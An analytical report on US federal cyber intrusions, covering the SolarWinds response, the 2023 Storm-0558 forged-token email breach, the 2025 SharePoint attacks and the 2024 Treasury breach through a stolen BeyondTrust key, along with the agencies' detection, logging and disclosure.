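CISA issued *Emergency Directive 21-01* on the evening of Sunday, December 13, 2020. It ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off Orion immediately and confirm this by noon the next day. No other measure was known to work at that point. The directive also required agencies to block traffic to and from outside machines running Orion, and to find and remove any accounts the hackers controlled.

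CISA's order risked destroying evidence, because switching off a server erases its working memory, which may hold the only record of what an intruder did there. CISA told agencies with the right expertise to copy the memory or disks first, but agencies without it had to disconnect immediately. Agencies with the weakest security teams were therefore the most likely to destroy evidence. CISA later clarified that an agency able to collect this evidence, or to hire someone who could, should unplug the server from the network but leave it running.

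The order required agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild those machines and reset every password stored in Orion. A large department could have a huge number of such machines. In January CISA replaced these requirements with more selective ones, which depended on what an agency had found in its own network.

Those rules divided federal networks into three categories. The first covered networks that had never run a tampered version of Orion. The second covered networks where the agency could show that Sunburst had only contacted the hackers' server, and the third covered those with evidence that the hackers had gone further. An agency could rebuild Orion and use it again on a network in the second category after a thorough investigation. It had to leave Orion disconnected on a network in the third and consult CISA.

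CISA allowed agencies to keep using Orion if they accepted the risk and installed a version that NSA had checked for the Sunburst backdoor. CISA acknowledged that this check did not cover accidental flaws in Orion's code. The hackers were well placed to find such flaws because they had spent a long time inside the system that builds Orion and probably knew its code well. But an agency that gave up Orion lost much of its view of its own network just when it was looking for intruders. Since neither choice was safe, it was reasonable to let agencies weigh the two risks.

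### The joint response and the trouble with sharing information

On December 16 the government announced a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body for handling a serious incident. The FBI led the investigation, CISA helped victims repair their networks, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinated intelligence, with support from the NSA. The group met daily at first and dissolved in April 2021.

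Officials from most of these agencies told GAO that the regular meetings had helped. Cooperation with companies had also let the government judge the scale of the intrusion and respond quickly. One company had discovered the operation and another had alerted Treasury, so the response would have been hard to run without them.

Sharing information was slower. Intelligence officers, police and companies worked under different secrecy rules, and people had to do much of the sharing by hand. Officials from CISA and the intelligence office both wanted a shared channel other than email. It would have been faster, and also safer, since the hackers were reading some victims' email.

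The National Security Council carried out a 60-day review of the government's response but restricted the result to official use, so GAO could publicly describe only its general themes. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, whose first task was to examine the SolarWinds compromise. The board still did not exist in December 2021, a year after the compromise was discovered.

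### Missing logs

An agency can work out what an intruder did only if its systems recorded it. GAO collected the reports that 23 large civilian agencies sent to CISA. Eleven said they had enough data to understand what might have happened in their cloud systems over the previous 180 days. Six said they did not have enough to determine what had happened on their networks. One could not answer, and the remaining five either did not respond or were not covered by the question.

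Five of the 23 agencies reported unusual activity and 14 reported none. A report of no unusual activity is weak evidence if the agency lacked adequate logs. Since six agencies were short of data, at least one of them was not among the five that reported unusual activity.

Some agencies kept their logs for 90 days, some for 180, and some kept none. When the intrusion became public on December 13, a 180-day log reached back only to mid-June, so it would have missed about the first 40 days of the hackers' access to Justice's email, which began around May 7. A 90-day log reached back only to mid-September and would have missed over four months of that access, as well as the start of the breach at Treasury.

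Twelve agencies gave GAO their reviews of the two incidents it examined, SolarWinds and a 2021 wave of attacks on Microsoft email servers. Eight said that gaps in their logs had prevented a quick response, and five had needed new tools or changes to existing ones. The White House set new logging rules in August 2021, but these could not recover missing records from 2020, so the agencies will probably never know about some of their losses.

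### The agencies that did not declare a major incident

Of the 24 large agencies GAO asked, five told Congress that SolarWinds was a major incident for them and 19 did not. Many of the 19 were probably never victims. Two said they had found no loss of information or successful exploitation, and a third had checked its systems and decided that the incident did not meet the definition of a major incident. The other 16 gave no explanation.

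The comparison with the White House's count of nine compromised agencies is more troubling. If all nine were among the 24 agencies in GAO's group, at least four did not declare a major incident. Some of the nine may have been smaller bodies outside that group, which would lower the minimum. An agency can also suffer a real intrusion that falls short of a major incident.

The definition of a major incident depends on likely harm, which leaves agencies a lot of discretion. An agency that can't tell what the hackers read will struggle to judge whether the loss was harmful. The seven-day deadline for telling Congress starts only when the agency has reasonable grounds to conclude that a major incident has occurred, so an agency with poor logs might never reach that point. Federal agencies reported 32,543 incidents in fiscal year 2021, of which seven were major and several of those were related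 to SolarWinds, according to OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report to Congress* (2022).

### Getting the hackers out

CISA gave agencies with evidence of further activity until July 16, 2021 to complete the removal steps that applied to them. By August, eight agencies had reported to CISA. Four had finished only the preparatory work, and what they found did not require them to go further. The other four had completed the removal steps or planned to, but with deviations from CISA's instructions.

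CISA had said that agencies needed to complete every step to remove the hackers fully. The deviations from these steps may have been sensible adjustments for unusual networks, and CISA was still reviewing them when GAO collected its information. CISA's work had given some confidence that the hackers were gone, but GAO warned in January 2022 that they might still have undiscovered access.

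## Intrusions through Microsoft products in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, about two years after agencies set out to remove the SVR's hackers, a group linked to China began reading email at the State and Commerce departments. The group had a signing key that belonged to Microsoft, whereas the SVR had stolen keys from one agency at a time.

Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 at the time and now calls it Antique Typhoon. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, since disbanded, was a panel of officials and private security experts. It gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft and both departments.

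### How a key for personal accounts opened government email

Microsoft runs one login system for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, and another for organisations. Each system signs its login tokens with its own keys, so a service that receives a token should check both that the signature is genuine and that the key belongs to the right system. Storm-0558's key dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for personal accounts, so it should not have given access to government email.

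The attack worked because Microsoft's mail service did not check whether a signing key belonged to the system for personal accounts or the one for work accounts. In 2018, Microsoft had begun publishing the details needed to check both systems' signatures in one place, for customers who wanted programs that accepted both kinds of account. The standard code it gave developers confirmed only that a signature was genuine, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). When the mail service started using the shared list in 2022, its developers wrongly assumed that this code also checked which system the key belonged to. After that, anyone with a signing key for personal accounts could forge a token for a work mailbox.

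The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key and the flaw together could open essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft 365's email service, anywhere in the world. The key could have opened some other Microsoft services too, though Microsoft was confident that the hackers had used it only for email.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But its staff replaced keys for personal accounts by hand, and they stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to that process. Microsoft had no system to alert staff when an active key was getting old.

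The faulty check ran on Microsoft's servers, so State and Commerce had nothing to patch. They also had no way to know about the flaw, which Microsoft itself had not noticed. Even when cloud companies find flaws that customers don't have to fix, they don't always publish them.

### How State noticed and Commerce did not

The State Department's security staff spotted unusual access to its email on June 15, 2023. The next day, an alert they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. It used a Microsoft log of mailbox access to flag programs that did not normally open mailboxes. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the staff ranked this one as moderate, but they investigated it and contacted Microsoft that day.

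Microsoft provided this log only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The licence alone would not have been enough, because the log is huge and the Board heard that few organisations studied it in detail. State's staff had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. CISA later re-enacted the theft using its own tokens and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log. Other victims could probably have caught the hackers too with access to the log and someone to watch it.

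Commerce did not have the premium licence and learned of its breach from Microsoft on June 23, a week after State's call. Microsoft first dated the intrusion to June 21, but later records moved the date back to June 6. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logging but could not supply older entries because it had never collected them.

Commerce also wanted to know whether the hackers had reached its bureaus, which include NIST. Microsoft shared only partial records, so Commerce could not assess this completely. Microsoft believes it identified everyone the hackers targeted, but Commerce could not fully verify that itself.

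Microsoft's investigators first thought, wrongly, that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over employees' devices. Microsoft's early advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to spend two days collecting devices from British victims. Microsoft recognised the forged tokens on June 26. In the Board's chronology, Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24, before it had worked out the key's role, so one of these dates is probably wrong. Once Microsoft cancelled the key, the hackers almost immediately switched to fake emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that the cancellation had worked.

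### Who lost email, and how much

The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board describes 13 compromised accounts there, an average of about 4,600 emails per account, which looks more like copying large parts of mailboxes than picking out particular messages.

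The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and the State Department's senior official for East Asia, Daniel Kritenbrink. Some of the other victims at the department were preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. The hackers also read the email of Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee.

The hackers could open almost any mailbox on the service, but they targeted only 22 organisations. Microsoft thinks they held back to avoid detection, much as the SVR had with Sunburst. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It may have been longer, because Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days.

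All of these totals depend heavily on Microsoft, since nobody else could identify most of the victims. Some victims mistook the warnings for spam, and Bacon thought Microsoft's email asking him to change his password might be a fraud. The FBI reached him a month later and explained that he had done nothing wrong.

### What Microsoft could not explain

When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Its investigators had drawn up 46 theories, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer able to break the encryption.

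In September 2023 Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory. According to Microsoft, the snapshot included the key by mistake, and staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network to study the crash. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer with access to that network.

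Soon after publishing this account, Microsoft realised that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It told the Board in November but did not correct the public account until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft still thinks it most likely that the key leaked through mistakes by its staff and that the hackers found it through the engineer's account.

The hackers did break into that account in 2021. The engineer had joined Microsoft when it bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, and Microsoft believes the hackers had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer a company login, which let the compromised device onto its corporate network. But Microsoft has no direct evidence linking this break-in to the key.

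Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its public account were "not material". The Board rightly disagreed, because customers who believe the supplier has found and closed a leak will judge the remaining risk very differently from those who know it might still be open. The Board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

### The Board's findings and Microsoft's response

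The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft". If Microsoft had replaced its keys automatically, the 2016 key would no longer have worked by 2023. If the mail service had made the missing check, the hackers could not have used the key to get into State or Commerce. Microsoft could also have caught the forgeries itself if it had looked for tokens that its systems had not produced.

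Other cloud companies already had similar protections. Google records the tokens it issues, where possible, so its systems can reject any token without a matching record. Oracle gives each customer a separate key, so a stolen key exposes only one customer. The companies described their own systems to the Board and had good reason to present them favorably. But the Board found that each protection it recommended was in use at one or more major providers, so Microsoft could hardly argue that they were impractical.

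By July 3, 2023, Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key, replaced its other signing keys and added the missing check. It now forbids staff from moving crash snapshots out of the secure network. In November 2023 it announced a wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited the company with significant effort to remove ageing technology. Rob Joyce represented NSA on the Board, so he had no obvious reason to be lenient with Microsoft.

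The Board as a whole was less reassured. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the SVR had broken into some of Microsoft's corporate email, and in March it disclosed that the hackers had also reached source code and internal systems. The Secure Future Initiative was only a few months old, so this was hardly a fair test of it. The Board still wanted Microsoft's chief executive to publish a reform plan with dates, and to consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. Microsoft had recently stopped charging extra for security logs, and the Board said other cloud companies should do the same.

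### The 2025 attacks on SharePoint

SharePoint is Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. Customers can use it as a cloud service or install it on their own servers, and the July 2025 attacks affected only the installed version. Defense One (2025) noted that federal SharePoint systems often hold sensitive information about how agencies operate.

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes how the attackers sent a crafted web request to a SharePoint server connected to the internet. Flaws in SharePoint let the request skip the login and run the attackers' commands. The attackers then planted a small script that copied the server's machine keys, secrets that can let their holder impersonate users. An attacker with those keys could get back in after the customer had fixed the flaws.

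Microsoft said that two Chinese state groups had exploited the flaws, and that a third group, probably also based in China, had used them to spread ransomware. The Chinese embassy objected to accusations made without solid evidence, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Eye Security, the Dutch company that spotted an early wave of the attacks, raised its estimate of the number of victims from about 60 to about 400 within days. It thought the real number could be much higher because some of the attack methods leave no trace.

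### Whether fast patching would have helped

Because the agencies ran these servers, their own patching and isolation mattered, but they still needed Microsoft to supply a fix that worked.

Microsoft released its first fixes on July 8, a day after the earliest known attempts to exploit the flaws. It later warned that attackers were using flaws that the July 8 update had only partly fixed, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). Complete fixes for every supported version were not ready until July 21.

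The government's statements conflict on whether attackers used the new variants. CISA (2025) added one variant to its list of exploited flaws on July 20. Two days later it revised its main alert, *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), to say that attackers were using the two original flaws and not the variants. If the revised alert is right, an agency that had promptly installed the July 8 update was probably safe, but prompt patching was not enough if attackers did use the variants. The evidence favours the view that they did, since CISA left the variant on its list and Microsoft told customers that the attackers' planted script was a sign that someone had exploited that variant.

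Isolation would have worked under either reading, because an outside attacker cannot send requests to a server that is not connected to the internet or that sits behind a separate login. Microsoft also said that a malware-scanning feature would have stopped attackers who had no login. Microsoft had switched the feature on by default in 2023, but customers had to set it to its strictest mode for the best protection.

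Patching was only part of the clean-up. CISA told organisations to change the machine keys, install the update, change the keys again and restart the web server. They also had to search for malicious files by hand, because some would load again after the restart.

### What happened at the agencies

The Department of Energy said the attacks began affecting it on Friday, July 18, before complete fixes existed. They reached the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose business networks the SVR had entered in 2020. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the attacks had affected "a very small number of systems" (*Microsoft SharePoint attacks ensnare 400 victims, including federal agencies*). The department knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) attributes the same account to an unnamed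 person familiar with the matter.

A later, more alarming report described a breach of NNSA's plant in Kansas City, which makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in the US stockpile. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* relays the story from the trade publication CSO Online. Much of the story depends on an unnamed source, and it doesn't establish whether the hackers were Chinese spies or Russian criminals.

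Slashdot dates the break-in to August, but the source said that federal responders were already at the plant by early that month. If the hackers got in on July 18 along with the other victims, the plant may have had no complete fix to install. If they got in during August, the fix was at least eleven days old, and the plant would have been slow to install it or to change keys that the hackers had already stolen.

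The Department of Homeland Security confirmed that hackers had breached it too, but said it had no evidence that they had taken data. Reporters also named the Education Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH's parent department told Claims Journal (2025) that it had "no indication that any information was breached". SecurityWeek reported that press estimates of the number of affected agencies ranged from four to more than a dozen. These reassurances from the departments all came within about a week of the first attacks, when agencies had barely started to investigate. The Justice Department's first statement on its SolarWinds losses had also sounded more reassuring than the details it gave later.

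SharePoint has remained a problem for agencies that run it themselves. In July 2026, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had accidentally left out of its May security bulletin (Scroxton, *US cyber agency warns over forgotten SharePoint flaw*, 2026). In August, Jones's *Researchers warn about chained SharePoint sequence* (2026) reported that attackers could combine two more flaws to run their own code and were already using one of them. Three days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026) told users to patch immediately. CISA then gave federal agencies until September 28 to deal with another exploited flaw, and this time also required them to check for signs of a break-in (eSecurity Planet, *SharePoint CVE-2026-65660 Exploited as CISA Deadline Hits*, 2026).

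### Dependence on one supplier

Many agencies get their email, logins and document storage from Microsoft, so one mistake by the company can expose all of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 departments share one supplier, and that hackers have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a key to everything it runs. Splitting the departments evenly among four equally secure suppliers would leave the average number breached at one a year. If thefts are independent, the chance of at least one department being breached in a year would rise from 5 percent to about 19 percent, but the chance of all 20 being breached would fall from 5 percent to less than one in 100,000.

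Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much worse it is to lose everything at once. For espionage it is probably a lot worse, because hackers can pick the most valuable mailboxes in the government, as Storm-0558 did. A supplier that holds so much also attracts more effort from hackers, so its 5 percent would be unlikely to stay at 5 percent. The products are also closely connected, and researchers told CyberScoop that intruders could use SharePoint to get deeper into a victim's network. Agencies may also need the supplier's own records to investigate its failure, as Commerce did in 2023.

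The counterargument is that a large supplier defends its systems better than a department can. Energy said it was only lightly affected in 2025 because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud. It was defending its own record, but the cloud version of SharePoint was unaffected. Cloud services are also faster to fix. In 2023 Microsoft fixed the flaw for every customer in under two weeks, and none of them had to install anything. In 2025 each customer had to patch its own servers, and days after the warnings researchers could still find 424 internet addresses with vulnerable servers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

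Using several suppliers also gives an agency more companies to watch, and hackers might breach any of them. In October 2025, for instance, the networking company F5 disclosed that government-backed hackers had stolen source code and details of unpublished flaws in its products (House Homeland Security Committee, *Cyber Threat Snapshot*, 2025).

This reply is a good argument for using the cloud instead of self-run servers, especially at agencies that struggle to patch. It is a much weaker one for relying on Microsoft alone, because Google and Amazon are also large and, on the Board's evidence, protected their login systems better in 2023. The Board wanted cloud companies to limit what any one key can open, for example by giving each customer its own, but it did not tell agencies to leave Microsoft. Limiting keys this way would remove much of the danger of a shared supplier while keeping the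 benefits of its size.

An agency that stays with one supplier can at least check on it. State used the same email service as Commerce and caught the theft because it had paid for detailed logs and had staff who could read them. Organisations that get the logs free still need people with that skill. The Board expected smaller organisations to find the analysis difficult, and many would need to pay someone else to do it.

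## The 2024 Treasury breach through a BeyondTrust remote-support key

In December 2024 BeyondTrust, a software supplier based in Georgia, told Treasury that hackers had been in the department's computers, much as Microsoft had alerted Commerce to a breach in 2023. The hackers had stolen a key to the online version of BeyondTrust's remote-support software and used it to reach computers at Departmental Offices, the Treasury headquarters where the SVR had read email in 2020.

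### Why one key opened customers' computers

When a technician uses a remote-support product, the technician and the computer being fixed usually both connect to a central server, which checks the technician's login and then links the two. The server can reach many kinds of device and is typically exposed to the internet by design, according to Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability in Beyond Trust Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access products*.

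Customers can run this server themselves or pay BeyondTrust to run it in the cloud, as Treasury's headquarters did. Each cloud customer gets its own copy, called an instance, with its own accounts for technicians. But BeyondTrust has to maintain all the instances, so its own programs need permissions that work across customers. The hackers stole an API key that had such permissions.

The attackers used the key to reset passwords on accounts in customers' instances. BeyondTrust has not published what the attackers did next at each customer, but the obvious next step was to sign in with a new password and open a session as a technician would.

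The hackers reset "local" passwords, which the instance itself stores and checks. Customers can instead have their technicians sign in through a separate login service, which BeyondTrust recommended after the breach, according to GBHackers' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025). That would have left the hackers fewer accounts to open with the key, but it might not have kept them out, because such products often keep a default administrator account with a local password for emergencies.

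Microsoft (2025) reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Silk Typhoon used API keys stolen from suppliers to reset this kind of account. The group then collected data from customers' devices, created extra users and cleared the logs of its actions. Microsoft did not name BeyondTrust, but the suppliers it described included companies that manage powerful accounts, which is BeyondTrust's main business.

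### How the hackers got the key

BeyondTrust published the results of its investigation in early 2025, and The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) quotes the main findings. The hackers first exploited a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet, in another company's application. This let them into a system in a BeyondTrust account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. From there they obtained the API key, which worked on a separate AWS account where BeyondTrust ran Remote Support.

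Companies divide their cloud systems between accounts so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. BeyondTrust had done this, but someone who broke into one account could get a key to another, so the division gave its customers little protection.

BeyondTrust was therefore a victim of a weakness in its own supply chain. It has not named the application, and Treasury probably did not know that its security depended on the software. Even a diligent customer that asked about BeyondTrust's products might not have thought to ask what else the company ran in its cloud accounts.

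The hackers used the key to enter 17 customers' instances, whereas the SVR exploited about 100 organisations in 2020. BeyondTrust has not said whether the key could have opened every cloud customer's instance. The hackers may have picked 17 targets from a much longer list, or BeyondTrust may have caught them while they were still working through it.

Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Looking Beyond FedRAMP* that BeyondTrust also held a federal security authorisation for cloud services, but GBHackers reported that the hackers did not affect the instances this authorisation covered.

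### The two flaws in BeyondTrust's own software

During the investigation, BeyondTrust found two previously unknown flaws in its remote-access products. The more serious one, CVE-2024-12356, let an attacker run commands on the server without signing in. The other, CVE-2024-12686, required administrator rights to exploit. BeyondTrust disclosed and patched both in mid-December, and CISA added them to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

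It is unclear what part the two flaws played in the breach. Cybersecurity Dive noted that BeyondTrust had not specifically explained their role, and the attackers could have got in through AWS and the stolen key without using either one. Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability* later described the more serious flaw as the one used to breach Treasury, but BeyondTrust has not said so.

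The flaws could fit in several ways, all of them guesses. A hacker who had reset an administrator's password would have had the rights needed to exploit CVE-2024-12686 and could have used it to get deeper into the server. CVE-2024-12356 would have been useful against customers who ran their own servers, where a key to BeyondTrust's cloud might not have worked. There may also have been two separate sets of attacks.

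The security firm Rapid7 (2025) found that, in every scenario it tested, an attacker could run commands through CVE-2024-12356 only by also exploiting a previously unknown flaw in PostgreSQL, a free database program. BeyondTrust said the hackers got into one of its AWS accounts through an application it did not name. Rapid7's finding does not show that this application was PostgreSQL, because Rapid7 was studying attacks on BeyondTrust's product, and nobody appears to have publicly connected the PostgreSQL flaw to the AWS break-in.

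Under any of these versions, Treasury could not have patched the server itself, because BeyondTrust ran it, and no patch existed until after the hackers had been found.

### From the first warning to the letter to Congress

The dates below come from the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, BeyondTrust's advisory as quoted in CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software*, and the U.S. Treasury Department's (2024) letter to the Senate Banking Committee.

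| Date in 2024 | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| About September | Hacking of Treasury begins, according to US court papers | |
| December 2 | BeyondTrust detects possibly unusual behaviour | Two to three months |
| December 5 | BeyondTrust confirms the problem and cancels the stolen key | 3 days |
| December 8 | BeyondTrust tells Treasury, according to Treasury | 3 days |
| December 30 | Treasury tells Congress | 22 days |

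If the court papers are right, the dwell time was two to three months, although accounts of the breach often begin on December 2 and make it look like a matter of days. That is far shorter than the SVR's 23 months at SolarWinds but still long enough to copy many files. The papers don't specify what happened in September, so the hackers may have spent some of that time preparing.

BeyondTrust and Treasury give conflicting dates for the warning. BeyondTrust said that on December 5 it notified the affected customers it knew of and suspended their instances. Treasury said it received the warning on December 8. BeyondTrust may not have identified Treasury as a victim by December 5, or its first notice may have gone to someone who did not pass it on.

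Cancelling the key did not undo the password resets, so if Treasury's instance was still running after December 5, hackers with a working password could have kept signing in for up to three days, though there is no public evidence that they did.

Treasury contacted CISA as soon as it knew of the attack and told Congress 22 days later. The seven-day deadline for telling Congress starts only once an agency has reasonable grounds to call an incident major, and Treasury's policy is to treat any intrusion by an advanced, persistent hacking group as major. Treasury therefore met the deadline if it first had those grounds on or after December 23. GBHackers dates law enforcement's attribution to December 19, which would make the letter to Congress four days late, but the site is not very reliable and Treasury has not given its own date.

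Treasury did not find the intrusion itself. The hackers worked outside normal hours to avoid detection, according to an internal Treasury report described in *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach* (Bleiberg and Tarabay, 2025). That would have kept employees from seeing their mouse pointers move on their own. The timing should also have been a clue, since a help desk has little reason to open sessions on hundreds of computers at night. Treasury told Congress that it had detailed logs, which helped it respond. Depending on what the logs recorded, someone comparing them with the help desk's list of jobs could plausibly have noticed sessions that no technician had started.

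### What the hackers took

According to Treasury's letter, the hackers reached "certain" workstations in Departmental Offices and "certain unclassified documents" on them. The letter does not give the number of workstations or documents, name any officials, or identify the offices involved. Treasury promised Congress more detail in a supplementary report within 30 days.

All more specific details come from press reports, based mostly on unnamed officials and the internal report, which Bloomberg News reviewed. Fortune's *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025), a Bloomberg story published on January 2, gave the first count, about 100 computers. Within about two weeks the count had grown to more than 400 laptops and desktops and more than 3,000 files. Early counts are often too low, and this one was low by a factor of four even though Treasury had good logs.

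The computers included those of Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, her deputy Wally Adeyemo, and Brad Smith, the acting under secretary. The hackers opened fewer than 50 files on Yellen's machine, a source told Bloomberg. (Engadget's *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's* calls these files classified, which seems to be a mistake, since the Bloomberg reporting describes them as unclassified.)

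The material reportedly included:

- drafts and notes for policy decisions, travel plans and some internal communications
- employees' usernames and passwords
- sensitive law-enforcement data
- material on investigations by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security

The Washington Post reported that the hackers had also breached the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US economic sanctions.

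Both Bloomberg stories report that the hackers did not get into Treasury's email or classified systems. They reached individual computers and took files from the hard drives. Three thousand files from 400 machines is an average of only seven or eight per machine, so the hackers either chose carefully or found little on most of them.

The sources disagree somewhat about how selective the hackers were. Two people familiar with the breach told Bloomberg in early January that the hackers had taken whatever was available and had been less stealthy than in other campaigns blamed on China. The later internal report described an apparent focus on sanctions, intelligence and international affairs. Both accounts could be true if the hackers chose which officials' computers to open but had no control over what those officials had saved there.

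This breach was also easier to end than the one in 2020. Investigators found no malware and no sign that the hackers had tried to keep long-term access, according to Engadget. Treasury took the BeyondTrust service offline and told Congress it had no evidence of continuing access. The hackers could still have used the stolen usernames and passwords elsewhere on the network until staff changed them.

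### Why unclassified files were worth stealing

Officials stressed that the files were unclassified, but Treasury does much of its most sensitive economic work on unclassified computers. A sanctions decision goes through many drafts before the department announces it, and a foreign government that reads them can learn who may be sanctioned and how strong the evidence is. A company that expects sanctions can move its money or hand its business to a firm nobody is watching.

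China had a particular reason to be interested in Treasury in 2024. During a visit to Beijing that April, Yellen warned that banks financing significant trade in military goods with Russia risked US sanctions. Treasury had not sanctioned any Chinese financial firm by early January 2025, as Fortune noted. Chinese officials would have wanted to know whether the threat was serious, and internal notes might have told them more than meetings could. No public evidence shows that the stolen files included such notes, but the hackers reportedly reached the offices likely to hold them.

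Material from the foreign-investment committee could also be valuable, because companies give the committee confidential information about their businesses and its staff work out which technologies and suppliers the government most wants to protect. Files on open investigations could help a Chinese buyer anticipate objections to a deal or structure a later one to attract less attention.

Even travel plans have some value, since they show where a senior official will be and whom they intend to meet.

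### Other federal agencies

BeyondTrust had federal contracts worth more than $4 million, and its customers included the departments of Defense, Justice and Veterans Affairs, so Treasury was not an unusual buyer. On January 6, 2025, CISA said there was no indication that the incident had affected any other federal agency. The Hacker News repeated that assessment after BeyondTrust finished its investigation.

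That conclusion rests partly on BeyondTrust's records, because each agency could see only its own instances, while the supplier could see all of them. A Defense Department spokesperson told Bloomberg that the department had received no notification from the company. This is reasonable evidence that Defense was not a victim, but it would be stronger if the department had said it had checked for itself. One of Bloomberg's sources said the other victims included law firms and nongovernmental organisations.

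### Attribution, sanctions and charges

In its letter, Treasury attributed the breach to a Chinese state-sponsored group "based on available indicators" but did not list them. The internal report identified the group as Silk Typhoon, also known as UNC5221.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called such accusations groundless and said they lacked evidence, according to OPB's *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024). Mao added that China opposes all forms of hacking.

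On January 17, 2025, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker whom it described as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The sanctions block any property Yin has in the United States and generally forbid Americans from doing business with him. Yin's alleged associates had reportedly broken into OFAC, the Treasury office that imposed the sanctions.

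The most specific public evidence came in March 2025, when the Justice Department unsealed indictments of Yin and a second man, Zhou Shuai. According to accompanying court papers, the rented servers used in the Treasury intrusion belonged to an account that Yin and his associates had set up and controlled. The FBI seized the servers. A link through an account is much better evidence than similar hacking methods, which other groups can copy.

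Zhou's part is less clear. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* describes him as a broker who sold stolen data, some of it obtained by Yin, and ties only Yin to the Treasury breach. The Justice Department charged ten other people on the same day, but their case concerns the company i-Soon and hacking that ended around 2023. Reports that twelve people faced charges over the Treasury breach are therefore wrong.

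The charges also make it less clear what "state-sponsored" means here. Prosecutors say Yin and Zhou worked for profit and sold data to various customers, only some of them connected to the Chinese government or military. Yet Treasury says Zhou had worked from a list of wanted information that almost certainly came from China's intelligence services. The government might have ordered the Treasury break-in, or the hackers might have broken in first and looked for a buyer afterwards, but the files would have reached much the same readers either way.

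Fortune (2025) reported that the Chinese embassy suggested the allegations were a "smear". Both men were still at large when the charges were announced, and the State Department offered up to $2 million for information leading to the arrest and conviction of each. If they stay in China, no court is likely to test the evidence. The US case is fairly convincing, but outsiders still have to trust the government's account of who controlled the servers.

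### BeyondTrust flaws exploited in 2026

Attackers have exploited at least two more flaws in BeyondTrust's products since then. The first, CVE-2026-1731, let an attacker run commands on a server without signing in. A security researcher found it and reported it privately to BeyondTrust, which released a patch, but attackers soon targeted customers who ran their own servers. Rapid7 published a full technical analysis on February 10, 2026, and CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog three days later. CISA wanted users to patch it before February 16, according to Qualys' *CISA Added BeyondTrust Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026).

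In July BeyondTrust patched two more critical flaws that could let attackers get past its login checks under certain settings. Nearly 2,000 copies of the software were reachable from the internet at the time, according to SC Media's *BeyondTrust warns of critical flaws in remote access software* (2026).

The attack disclosed in October was more serious because the hackers found the flaw before BeyondTrust did. They first exploited it on August 29, and BeyondTrust announced it on October 15, so customers went about seven weeks without a fix. Greig (2026), in *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day*, reported that the hackers could take every credential stored on the server. They also changed files that survive a restart or a settings reset, so the patch alone would probably not have removed the hackers.

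Mandiant attributed the attack to UNC5221, one of the names in Treasury's internal report. If both attributions are right, the group that breached Treasury attacked the same supplier's software again less than two years later. Mandiant said the group had a deep understanding of how BeyondTrust's servers work inside. The group may have learned some of this while in BeyondTrust's systems in 2024, but it could also have bought or stolen a server and taken it apart.

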